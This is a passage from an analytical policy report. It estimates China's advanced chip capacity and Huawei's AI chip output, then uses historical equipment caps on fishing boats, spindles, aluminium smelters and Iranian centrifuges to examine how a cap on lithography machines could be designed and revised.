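The biggest drop is between the second and third rows, because China uses at most about 15% of its immersion capacity for advanced chips. Making those chips also requires etching, deposition and inspection equipment, and export rules restrict what SMIC's most advanced plants can buy. Shortages of this other equipment probably limit advanced output more than the number of lithography machines does, although nobody outside the plants can say which type is scarcest.

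### SMIC's advanced capacity

SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips in 2022, and in 2023 it supplied the processor for a new Huawei phone. It began making Ascend dies in quantity only in the third quarter of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. By June 2026 it was shipping N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) found that N+3 is as dense as TSMC's N6. SMIC reached that density by using multi-patterning heavily, so it probably needs more machine time for each wafer than it did in 2022.

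A second Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun 7 nm production. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* suggests that the company might be using older ASML machines, and that its capacity at the end of 2026 will mainly support small-scale production.

Estimates of total advanced capacity differ widely. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called those numbers conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (February 2026), citing Nikkei, put the whole country's output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month. Part of the difference may be that the first estimate is of capacity and the second of output, since a new production line can take many months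 to fill. Even so, a regulator who knew the exact number of machines would be unsure of advanced wafer output by a factor of two or more.

### SMIC's yields

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and rumours about them differ even more. The 20% figure for its 5 nm process dates from early 2025. That July, Sohail's *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* reported a tipster's much higher figure, which others disputed. Bloomberg's sources called Chinese yields underwhelming.

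The two numbers could both be true if they refer to different dies. In an Epoch AI example, a 137 mm² phone processor yields 70%. Under the Poisson model, that implies 0.26 defects per cm², and a 665 mm² die on the same line would yield 18%. If the phone chip yielded 60%, the larger die would yield 8%. Without knowing the die size, an outsider can't tell whether SMIC's yields tripled in 2025 or didn't change.

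Huawei's designs are better evidence that yields were poor. The Ascend 950 has much smaller dies than the 910C and is weaker on paper. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests this could mean that SMIC was struggling to make powerful AI chips, and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield.

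If so, the change was well worth making. At 0.26 defects per cm², the smaller die yields 35%, and a wafer provides about 51 good dies instead of 14. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, and a 950 about 0.5 times. A wafer of 910C dies therefore provides enough chips to match nearly six H100s, while a wafer of 950 dies provides enough to match about 13. Huawei could more than double its computing output per wafer by designing a less powerful chip, even if SMIC's defect density stayed the same. The gain per machine would be a little smaller if N+3 takes more exposure passes.

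### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Public estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. McGuire lists the lower estimates, including a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 for China and a range of 300,000 to 400,000 from people who knew Huawei's plans. He based his median case on the top of that range, 400,000, and doubled it for his high case.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
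|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | under 1 million | |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

McGuire describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate for 2025, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He says their firm, SemiAnalysis, forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. Their article gives a very similar range for 2026, assuming Huawei could use only Chinese memory, so he may have mixed up the years. His high case is therefore closer to the other detailed estimates than his median is.

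The exact number of chips matters less in a comparison with American output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips will provide as much computing as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. McGuire gets 4% in his high case, with two million chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. That would put China at about 3% of the American total, although IFP compared countries and the other two compared companies.

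### Is memory or logic the constraint?

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that HBM had become the bottleneck. China had acquired 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Each Huawei 910C uses eight stacks, so those were enough for about 1.6 million chips. They expected CXMT to make only about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million chips if it had had HBM for all its logic dies.

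They concluded that without smuggling China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI instead expects output nearly to double, and its estimate matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations. The two analyses agree closely on Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI thinks will supply about 240,000 chips. (This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's production.) The difference lies in the other sources of memory:

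| Memory for Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips |
|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power DRAM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM left over from 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of the chips don't use HBM. Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory for the stage when an AI model reads the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei evidently preferred making slower chips to making none. Patel and colleagues were right that the option has a drawback, since this version moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second and the HBM version at 4.

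Other analysts think SMIC's 7nm wafer capacity is the real limit. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (July 2026) called it a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips. In *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup*, TrendForce (2025) warned that competition for the same capacity could sharply limit Cambricon, a Huawei rival that hoped to triple its output.

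Which side is right depends largely on the disputed capacity figures. If SMIC makes all the logic dies for Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascends, at the yields calculated above, and packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, Huawei would need about 10,700 wafers a month. That is about a fifth of SMIC's advanced capacity if Patel and colleagues are right, which would leave plenty for phone chips and Cambricon. If China makes fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month, Huawei's AI chips would take more than half of them, and logic wafers would be scarce for everyone else.

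Both constraints could also apply at once to different companies. Huawei is SMIC's most important customer and can probably get the wafers it wants, so it runs out of memory before it runs out of wafers. Cambricon has to wait for SMIC to allocate it wafers. A lack of immersion machines in China does not explain either company's chip shortage.

The memory shortage should ease. Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it gives to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT already makes more than 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, so it could get there mostly by converting existing lines. Conversion depends more on equipment for drilling and stacking dies than on lithography machines, so a cap on immersion machines would do little to prevent the increase. Epoch AI expects each chip's performance to become the larger problem by 2028,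 and notes that if Huawei responded by putting more logic in each chip, SMIC's wafer output could become the bottleneck.

### What explains the growth since 2024

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. If it makes 1.5 million in 2026, output will have roughly tripled in two years, while China's immersion fleet was also growing quickly. A regulator who saw only those two trends might reasonably conclude that the new machines had produced the additional chips.

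In 2024 and 2025, Huawei's Ascend output mostly didn't depend on China's immersion scanners, because Huawei was using dies from Taiwan. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in breach of American export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. The Ascends shipped in those two years contained roughly two million dies. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites an estimate by the think tank CSIS that about three-quarters of 910Cs survive packaging, which would raise the number of dies needed to about 2.6 million. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years. SMIC also made some dies, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many went into finished chips.

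Production delays also make it harder to link machines to chip output. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the Ascend chip that uses it. Installing a new machine and bringing its production line to full output adds to the delay, so some of the machines China bought in 2024 may have had little effect on AI chip output before 2026.

Yield might explain much of the increase in output from 2024 to 2026 or almost none of it, because the published yield figures for 2025 differ by a factor of more than three, which is as large as the increase itself. Huawei's switch to smaller dies probably raised the number of good dies per wafer in 2026, but that was a change in design.

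Memory explains more of the increase in chip output than any other factor. The 2025 chips used foreign HBM, and according to Patel and colleagues, memory supply kept Huawei from making more of them. In 2026, 750,000 chips will use ordinary DRAM, slightly more than the entire increase over 2025. The new chips are weaker, however, so computing output will rise by about 53% in 2026, while the number of chips rises by nearly 90%. This estimate uses Epoch AI's conversion and counts a single-die 910B as half a 910C, which makes the 2025 chips equivalent to about 575,000 H100s.

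None of this shows how fast computing output per immersion machine grows in China. Measuring that requires knowing how many machines are used for AI chips, how many dies SMIC makes and what share of them work, and all three are secret. The fleet also kept growing, so China has never had to find out how much more it could get from a fixed number of machines. Its plants may have passed up improvements they would make under a cap, because buying another machine was easier.

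### If the fleet stopped growing at 350

A sales ban like the one in the MATCH Act could change that. China's published and reported plans give some idea of when a fleet that can't grow would start to limit AI output. TrendForce reports a target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and a more ambitious goal of adding another 500,000 by 2030.

The first target, 100,000 wafers a month, would need about 100 immersion machines if each processed 1,000 wafers a month. With 350 machines, China could reach it by moving some of them from making older chips, if it could get the other equipment and keep the machines serviced. At a yield of 35%, 100,000 wafers a month would supply enough Ascend 950 dies for about 30 million chips a year before packaging losses, 20 times Huawei's expected output in 2026. China would run out of memory for the chips long before it used all those dies.

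The second target would need about 600 machines at today's output per machine, more than a frozen fleet would have. China could still reach it if it halved the number of immersion passes per wafer, perhaps by moving less critical layers to older machines. The 600,000 wafers would then take 300 machines, leaving only 50 for all the other chips and memory China makes with immersion lithography.

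## What happened when other industries capped equipment?

Other industries have had equipment caps, some for decades, so they can show how a cap works in a way that China's growing immersion fleet can't. Canada limited its salmon boats, Japan froze its cotton spindles, China capped its aluminium smelters, and a 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium centrifuges. Output per unit rose by less than 1% a year in aluminium and by roughly 2% a year in fishing and spinning. In uranium enrichment, newer centrifuges could have raised it about fivefold, and the negotiators wrote much of the agreement to prevent that.

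### Bigger boats in British Columbia

In 1969 Canada began to limit the number of commercial salmon boats off British Columbia, because too many were chasing the same fish and the government wanted a smaller fleet. Each licence belonged to a particular boat, but the owner could retire that boat and license a new one in its place. The economists Peter Pearse and James Wilen, who studied the programme in 1979, found that owners kept investing in bigger and better boats.

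Officials responded by limiting tonnage as well, so a new boat could have no more tonnage than the boats it replaced. An owner could still retire five 10-ton boats and build one 50-ton boat without changing the fleet's total tonnage. But a large boat can carry bigger nets and work in worse weather, so it may well catch more than the five small ones did.

Pearse was later the sole commissioner of a federal inquiry into Pacific fisheries policy, and Pearse (1982) set out a new framework for commercial licensing. A major revision came in 1996, 27 years after the original limit. *Fleet Reduction in British Columbia's Commercial Salmon Fisheries* (Muse, 1999) describes how the government redefined each licence by fishing area and type of gear. Owners who wanted to fish more areas or use more types of gear could "stack" several licences on one boat. The government also spent C$80 million buying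 back licences, and paid for another round of buybacks in 1998.

It bought the licences but not the boats, so the owner of a retired salmon boat could still put it to some other use. A regulator who reduced a cap on lithography machines would also have to decide whether to leave the surplus machines with their owners. The regulator would probably want them destroyed or stored under seal, since their use may be harder to spot than unlicensed fishing.

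### Tonnage, engine power and fish finders

The European Union caps the total tonnage and total engine power of each member state's fishing fleet. A new boat may join only if boats with at least as much tonnage and power leave. Capping tonnage and power works better than capping the number of boats because it stops an owner from replacing a small boat with a large one, but it leaves out most of what is on board.

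Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly, of the research project Sea Around Us, reviewed more than 50 studies of how much better boats had become at catching fish. SeafoodSource reports that the average gain was about 2% a year, from equipment such as satellite navigation, echo-sounders and acoustic cameras. None of this equipment has to add tonnage or engine power. At that rate, a boat's catching power doubles in 35 years, though a particular European fleet could be well above or below the average.

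If salmon boats in British Columbia also improved by 2% a year, each had about 1.7 times its original catching power by 1996, on top of whatever the owner gained by building a bigger boat. Palomares and Pauly call this technological creep. According to their university, UBC, fisheries managers usually ignore it, as do most of the scientists who advise them. Pauly blames short-term studies that count only boats or something similar. Over three years, a 6% gain would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in a fishery.

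EU rules bar a country from replacing fishing boats that it has paid owners to scrap, but they don't lower capacity limits when the remaining boats get better electronics. The EU relies on catch quotas for many species to control what the fleet takes, so it doesn't depend on capacity limits alone.

Fish stocks limit how much a fleet can catch, but chip plants have no such natural limit. If every boat doubles its catching power, the fleet doesn't land twice as many fish for long, and managers can close the season early. Boats also improve far more slowly than Nvidia's AI chips, whose performance per die has doubled about every two years since 2020.

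### Japan's registered spindles

Japan's cap on spinning machines is closer to a cap on lithography machines, because it counted factory equipment. A spindle is the rotating pin that twists fibres into yarn, and the industry measured a mill's size by its number of spindles. Japan had 9.0 million cotton spindles in 1956, about three-quarters of its pre-war peak, according to *Japan's Postwar Economy*. That was already more than the industry needed.

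A 1956 law required firms to register their spinning equipment and use only what they had registered. Kiyota and Okazaki (2009) explain in *Industrial Policy Cuts Two Ways* that the government could have approved new registrations each year if it expected a shortage. It approved none, and the number of registered spindles did not rise after 1957.

In 1959 the government decided that 1.28 million spindles were still surplus and told firms to stop using them. Each firm had to idle 7.5% of its first 7,000 spindles and 15% of the rest, so a firm with 107,000 spindles had to idle 15,525, or about 14.5%. A 1960 amendment added fines for firms that disobeyed, and in 1961 the government cut both rates by a fifth. Some firms still reported idling a smaller or larger share than the rules specified, and Kiyota and Okazaki could not tell whether they had broken the law or filled in the form wrongly.

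The government controlled spindles, and until April 1961 it also allocated the foreign currency that mills needed to buy raw cotton abroad. A firm that found a way to spin faster could not have made much more yarn without more cotton. The industry's trade association called the currency allocation system the central pillar of regulation, and in 1959, with the end of import controls approaching, it asked the government for a replacement.

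Kiyota and Okazaki conclude that the policy effectively controlled firms' output. Their main evidence is that the ten largest firms kept about 48% of the market from 1957 to 1964 even though they were less productive than their smaller rivals. That is good evidence that small firms couldn't expand at the expense of large ones, but weaker evidence about whether the cap held down the industry's total output, which a regulator of chip plants would want to know.

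Their data allow an estimate of that. The firms they studied had 17% fewer workers in 1964 than in 1956, while output per worker grew by an average of 5.6% a year until 1959 and 2.8% a year after that. These figures imply that total output rose by only about a tenth in eight years. By the end, the average firm had about 8% of its spindles idle, so each working spindle was making perhaps a fifth more yarn than in 1956, or about 2% more each year. The estimate is rough because the averages give small firms as much weight as large ones, and longer hours could account for some of the gain.

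Faster machines evidently did not cancel out the cap's effect in its first eight years. In 1964, a new law made it easier for firms to install them. A firm that scrapped idle spindles could now install half as many new ones, or put some of its other idle spindles back to work. For example, a mill with 10,000 registered spindles, 1,000 of them idle, could scrap the idle ones and install 500 new ones. Its registered total would fall to 9,500, but its working total would rise from 9,000 to 9,500. The new spindles might also be faster.

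Korenaga (2017), in *Are Picked-up Losers Really Losers?*, finds that the rule increased the amount of usable equipment in 1965. By the end of that year the industry was running an officially approved cartel to restrict production, and the government suspended the rule while the cartel lasted. A cap on lithography machines could also increase the amount of usable equipment if it let a company trade broken or idle machines for working ones.

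From 1968 the government and the industry paid firms to scrap spindles. The payments were a much more direct way to shrink the industry:

| Scrapping round | Spindles scrapped | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 850,000 | Every firm had to scrap 6.35%; some volunteered more |
| 1972–73 | 1.1 million | Voluntary, at government expense |
| 1978–79 | about 1.5 million | Voluntary, with loans for small firms |

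Registration ended in June 1970, before the last two rounds. In 1972–73, firms that sold spindles and stayed in business had to promise not to add capacity for ten years. They also left a fifth of the payment as a deposit, which they would lose if they broke the promise.

The Japanese case probably makes equipment caps look easier than they would be for AI chips. The spinners had too many machines and wanted higher prices, so many welcomed a limit on everyone's output. Their trade association published spindle counts twice a year and helped persuade reluctant firms. AI chipmakers, who can sell everything they produce, would be much less cooperative.

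### China's aluminium ceiling

Since 2017 the Chinese government has capped the country's total aluminium smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year, regardless of the number of smelters. The cap applies to how much the plants are rated to produce, though people often describe it as a limit on actual production.

A smelter makes aluminium by passing an electric current through a row of cells filled with alumina, the refined ore, dissolved in molten salt. Every thousand amperes can produce about 8 kg of metal per cell per day, less a few per cent for losses. A cell running at 500,000 amperes with 94% efficiency makes about 3.8 tonnes a day. Engineers can get about 1% more metal from the same cell by raising the current 1%, provided the cell can handle the extra heat.

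The government enforced the ceiling from the start, and by the end of 2017 it had halted 11.6 million tonnes of capacity that was illegal or broke its rules, according to Reuters (2026). Anyone who wanted to build a smelter had to close an old one with the same capacity. Companies could also buy operating rights from each other if the seller shut its plant for good. Aluminum Market Update, a trade publication, suggests that bids could now approach $1,000 per tonne of yearly capacity, which would make the rights for a 500,000-tonne smelter worth nearly $500 million.

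Replacing old plants made China's smelting industry more efficient without increasing its rated capacity. A smelter owner who builds a better plant has to count all of its rated capacity toward the ceiling, so the new plant uses as much of the ceiling as the old one did. Under the cap on salmon boats, by contrast, an owner could gain capacity by building a better boat.

Production took years to reach the limit. In February 2025 Chinese aluminium smelters had 45.81 million tonnes of capacity and were producing at a rate of 43.64 million tonnes a year, according to SMM's *With a growth rate of 2.6%, what happens when China's aluminium production peaks?* They made 45.02 million tonnes in all of 2025 and 22.34 million in the first half of 2026, 2.2% more than in the same half of 2025, according to AlCircle's *Aluminium nears 46Mt, exceeds 45Mt cap?* From March 2026 they produced at a rate slightly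 above 45 million tonnes a year.

Most of that growth came from using idle capacity. That can't continue, because smelters were already using 99.7% of their effective capacity in August 2026, according to an estimate by the consultancy AZ Global. Further growth has to come from capacity creep, the small gains that engineers get from existing cells. Ritenbaugh, in *AMU Summit*, reports an estimate from the research firm CRU that this could add more than 200,000 tonnes in a year. That is a little under 0.5% of the ceiling.

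So the cap has held to within about 1%, though it has limited output for less than two years. Estimates of capacity differ by more than a year's creep. CRU puts the official ceiling at 45.3 million tonnes, while AZ Global puts effective capacity at 45.26 million and SMM's figure is half a million higher. A regulator would struggle to prove a small violation, but it would matter little when output per cell grows so slowly.

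The government has left the ceiling in place, and Chinese companies have built abroad instead. A new Chinese-owned smelter in Indonesia can make 480,000 tonnes a year, and a Chinese company plans 2.4 million tonnes of capacity in Kazakhstan. Reuters reports that the first phase of a smelter in Angola used equipment shipped from China, probably from a plant that closed to make room for a new one. A cap on one country's plants doesn't limit equipment moved abroad, so a chip treaty would have to track each lithography machine across borders. That should be easier than tracking smelter parts because there are so few lithography machines.

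A limit on wafer starts would count the extra wafers from a faster lithography machine, just as China's ceiling counts the extra aluminium from a better smelter. But it would not count the extra computing that a better chip design gets from each wafer. Aluminium doesn't have this problem, because a tonne in 2026 is the same as a tonne in 2017.

### Iran's 5,060 centrifuges

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), came closest to the kind of cap AI researchers might want. It limited machines because other countries feared what the machines might produce, and international inspectors counted them.

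Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations generally need up to 5%, and weapons usually about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form, and the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. One machine enriches the uranium very little, so engineers connect a hundred or more in a cascade, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

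The output of a centrifuge can't be measured in kilograms alone, because a kilogram at 90% takes far more work than a kilogram at 4%. Engineers use separative work units (SWU) instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* traces the idea to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 gave each batch of uranium a value that depends on its mass and on the share of uranium-235, x. For one kilogram the value is:

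V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Separative work is the total value of what comes out, including the waste, minus the value of what went in. If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67% takes about 4.7 SWU, and a kilogram enriched to 90% takes about 193. One bomb needs roughly 28 kg of 90% enriched uranium, or about 5,400 SWU, close to the Washington Institute's figure of 5,000.

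The JCPOA's *Annex I* limited Iran for ten years to 5,060 working centrifuges at its Natanz plant, all of them first-generation IR-1s. The model mattered as much as the number. The next table shows what 5,060 machines of different models could do. Its IR-1 figure comes from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), and the IR-2m figure from the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges*.

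| Model | SWU per machine per year | SWU per year from 5,060 machines | Months to reach 5,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 0.8 | 4,000 | 15 |
| IR-2m | 3.67 | 18,600 | 3 |
| IR-6, as it performed | about 4.2 | 21,000 | 3 |
| IR-6, as analysts had expected | 6.5 | 33,000 | 2 |

The two IR-6 rows differ because *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) found that the model was achieving only about two-thirds of its expected output. Estimates also differed for the oldest machine, the IR-1. The Washington Institute says American officials assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU, while Iran used 0.66. These gaps resemble the one between the rated speeds of ASML's machines and their speeds in real plants.

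If the agreement had capped only the number of centrifuges, Iran could have replaced its IR-1s with IR-2ms and had more than four times the capacity without breaking the agreement. So the agreement let Iran replace a centrifuge only with another of the same model, and only after inspectors had confirmed that the old one had failed. Iran could make new IR-1s only when its stock of spares fell to 500 or below. Inspectors could monitor every rotor tube, and the machines that made them, for 20 years.

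Research was another way around the cap, because a country that has perfected a better centrifuge can install it quickly once it decides to leave an agreement. Iran was therefore allowed to test newer models only in small numbers, such as a single IR-5 and at most ten IR-4s in a cascade. It also had to remix the enriched and depleted uranium from its IR-6 and IR-8 tests so that they produced no stockpile.

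The limit on the stockpile was as important as any of the limits on machines. Most of the work in making weapons-grade uranium is in the early stages. A country that already had about 840 kg of uranium at 3.67% would need only about 1,500 SWU to make enough for a bomb, instead of 5,400. The agreement allowed Iran 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. Without that limit, Iran could have complied with the centrifuge cap for several years while accumulating enough low-enriched uranium to make the material for a bomb in a few more months.

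Before the agreement took effect in January 2016, inspectors certified that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium stockpile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The removed centrifuges went into monitored storage at Natanz, but they were still a weak point because Iran could reinstall them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimated that Iran would need at least 12 months to make enough uranium for a bomb with its permitted machines, but only seven months if it also reinstalled its stored IR-2m centrifuges.

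The same report describes a confidential plan for what would happen after year 10, when Iran could start to use better machines. The permitted number depended on how much each machine produced. If an IR-4 produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could have 3,500 of them by the end of year 13. If it produced 5 SWU or more, Iran could have 2,500. In between, the number fell as output per machine rose, so that total capacity stayed near 12,500 SWU. For example, an IR-4 that produced 4 SWU would have allowed Iran about 3,100 machines.

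This cap limited output but was expressed as a number of machines. It allowed total capacity to grow to about two and a half times its earlier level while the number of machines fell by 30% to 50%. Its one gap was that the limit stopped falling at 2,500 machines, so Iran could have had 15,000 SWU if it had got 6 SWU from each. Another clause adjusted the limit every eight months when measured performance changed. That might have closed the gap, but the Institute thought the text was ambiguous.

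The agreement collapsed before anyone could find out. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By May 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, Iran had about 18,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, according to Iran Watch. That was 3.6 times the old limit. At the outputs given above, and about 3.3 SWU for an IR-4, their capacity was roughly 45,000 SWU, 11 times that of 5,060 IR-1s, so average output per machine had tripled.

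The cap therefore worked while both sides observed it, but it ended for political reasons before its formula for newer machines could be tested. Counting centrifuges also required access for inspectors, and Iran stopped letting them monitor centrifuge production in 2021. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let them return to the bombed sites or visit another enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared a year earlier.

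Much of this would be hard to copy for chips. Iran enriched uranium at very few sites and sold almost none of it, so freezing its technology cost the world economy nothing. Chip plants supply phones, cars and hospitals, and a ban on better processes would affect all of them. The chip equivalent of the stockpile limit would be a limit on the number of AI chips a country owns, which might be worth having because chips made under an equipment cap accumulate in data centres for years. However, AI chips lose value as better ones appear, while uranium-235 decays so slowly that a stockpile stays useful indefinitely.

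### Which caps held, and why

| Cap | Unit | Output per unit | Second limit | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia salmon, from 1969 | Boats, later tonnage too | Rose as owners built bigger, better boats | Fishing seasons | Yes, repeatedly |
| EU fishing fleets | Tonnage and engine power | Up about 2% a year, if typical | Catch quotas | Not for better equipment |
| Japanese spinning, 1956–70 | Registered spindles | Up roughly 2% a year to 1964 | Raw cotton, until 1961 | Yes, in 1960 and 1964 |
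| Chinese aluminium, from 2017 | Tonnes of capacity | Creep of about 0.5% a year | None on alumina | No |
| Iranian enrichment, from 2016 | IR-1 centrifuges | Little room to grow under the deal | Uranium stockpile | Planned, but never used |

The aluminium and centrifuge caps limited output best, and Japan's did fairly well until the government loosened it. The salmon cap did worst. There are too few cases to separate the causes cleanly, but how each cap treated replacements explains more than anything else. Under the salmon cap, Canada at first let an owner swap any boat for a better one. Iran had to replace an IR-1 with an IR-1, and a Chinese company has to close as much smelting capacity as it opens. Both rules prevented the sudden jumps that new equipment brings, leaving only the slow gains from running old equipment better.

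The pace of improvement also mattered, mainly because it determined how long a cap could go without revision. Even slow improvement eventually weakens a cap that nobody revises. A gain of 2% a year did little harm to Japan's cap in eight years, but in a fishery the same rate would add about 70% over 27 years.

Limiting materials as well as equipment was helpful but not essential. China's aluminium cap has held without a limit on materials, even though alumina is cheap and plentiful. Japan and Iran had material limits that would have prevented some of the growth in output if machines had improved faster than expected. Iran's stockpile limit also stopped a legal rate of production from adding up to a dangerous total, which no cap on machines could do.

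A cap on lithography machines could borrow the rule that owners may replace a machine only with the same model. Exposure passes per machine would then grow by perhaps 5% to 10% a year, instead of 10% to 20% with free replacement, but that is still several times the rate in fishing, spinning or smelting. ASML would also have to keep making old models, or at least keep enough spares, as Iran did with its IR-1s. The rule would not limit gains from chip design, which have no counterpart in the other industries. A better lithography machine is like a better centrifuge, but better chip design is like making a kilogram of enriched uranium do eight times as much after six years, which nobody has found a way to do.

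## When should a cap be revised, and in what unit?

How long a cap can go without revision depends on how fast output per machine grows and how much extra output the parties will accept. If output per machine grows at a yearly rate g, and the parties tolerate an excess of t over the agreed output, they need to revise the cap after this many years:

Years until revision = ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(1 + g)

After n years of compound growth, each machine makes (1 + g)ⁿ times as much as it did at the start. The parties have to act when that multiple reaches 1 + t, so solving for n gives the deadline.

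Suppose machines expose 50% more wafers per hour after four years. The fourth root of 1.5 is about 1.107, so throughput grows by 10.7% a year. If the parties tolerate throughput up to 25% above its starting level, the cap lasts ln(1.25) ÷ ln(1.107), or about 2.2 years. If the machines improved by only 2% a year, as fishing boats typically do, it would last about 11 years.

That interval is right only if the parties care about wafers. If they care about computing, g also has to include improvements in chips. Nvidia's performance per die has grown by about 41% a year since 2020, or 27% without the contribution of denser processes.

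| What improves | Growth per year | 10% excess after | 25% excess after | 100% excess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput only | 10.7% | 11 months | 2.2 years | 6.8 years |
| Throughput and chip design | 41% | 3 months | 8 months | 2.0 years |
| Throughput, chip design and density | 56% | 3 months | 6 months | 1.6 years |

The last row is a little too pessimistic for the regulator, because denser processes usually need more exposure passes per wafer.

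Revising the cap after a 25% excess means removing 20 of every 100 machines to return to the agreed computing output. If output per machine grows by 56% a year, holding total output constant would mean removing 36% of the machines every year, leaving 11 of the original 100 after five years. Few owners would agree to that, so the parties would probably let computing output grow at some agreed annual rate, a. The formula's denominator then becomes ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + a). If they allow 30% growth a year while output per machine grows by 56%, a 25% tolerance lasts 1.2 years instead of six months.

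The parties can also delay the first revision by setting the initial cap low. If that cap permits 20% less than the agreed output, output can grow from 0.8 to 1.25 times the agreed level before the cap has to be revised. That doubles the interval, to 4.4 years if only throughput is growing, but at the start the owners get less output than they were promised.

The formula gives the date when a new cap must take effect, so work on it has to begin earlier. If measurement, negotiation and the removal of machines take a year, the regulator should start about 14 months after the previous revision in the throughput-only case. At 56% growth, even starting on the day of the previous revision would be too late.

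### Drift and jumps

Some changes arrive too suddenly for a schedule. Each of these could use up a 25% tolerance by itself:

| Event | Possible rise in output from the same number of machines | Where a regulator could see it coming |
|---|---|---|
| New machine class (High-NA EUV on some layers) | 40% | ASML's delivery records |
| Big upgrade (from 230 to 330 wafers per hour) | 43% | ASML's upgrade sales |
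| New process (TSMC's N3B to N3E) | 32% | The chipmaker's announcements to customers |
| Shift in the binding constraint (end of the hypothetical plant's memory shortage) | 50% | Memory prices and production |

A regulator should start a review when the warning appears, because the tolerance will be gone by the time output rises. For smaller jumps, the regulator can move the next review forward instead. At 10.7% annual growth, a sudden 10% gain uses up about 11 months of the interval between reviews.

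*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a procedure that would suit such jumps. The head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the limits on AI training, on the size of unmonitored chip clusters and on research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty council approved it. This power does not cover the yearly limit on chip production, so the drafters would have to extend it to cover a machine cap. Thirty days is enough time to stop a plant from installing an upgrade, but not to dismantle a row of lithography machines safely.

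### Six units compared

A cap would need fewer revisions if it counted something closer to computing output. The table compares six units, ordered from furthest from computing output to closest.

| Unit | Growth it misses | What inspectors need | Easiest way to cheat | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | All growth per machine | A walk through the plant, delivery records | Hide machines, or declare working ones broken | Very few |
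| Machines weighted by rated speed | Better use of machines, fewer passes, yield, chip design, AI share | Model numbers, upgrade records | Conceal a software upgrade | Few |
| Exposure passes | Fewer passes per wafer, yield, chip design, AI share | Machine logs | Edit the logs | Machine speeds, details of the process |
| Wafer starts | Yield, chip design, AI share | Wafer deliveries, production records | Record production wafers as test wafers | Plant output, size of orders |
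| Good AI dies | Chip design | Test results for every wafer | Report good dies as scrap | Yields |
| Total performance of AI chips shipped | Better memory, links and software | Finished chips, samples to test | Divert chips, or understate their speed | Sales, some unreleased designs |

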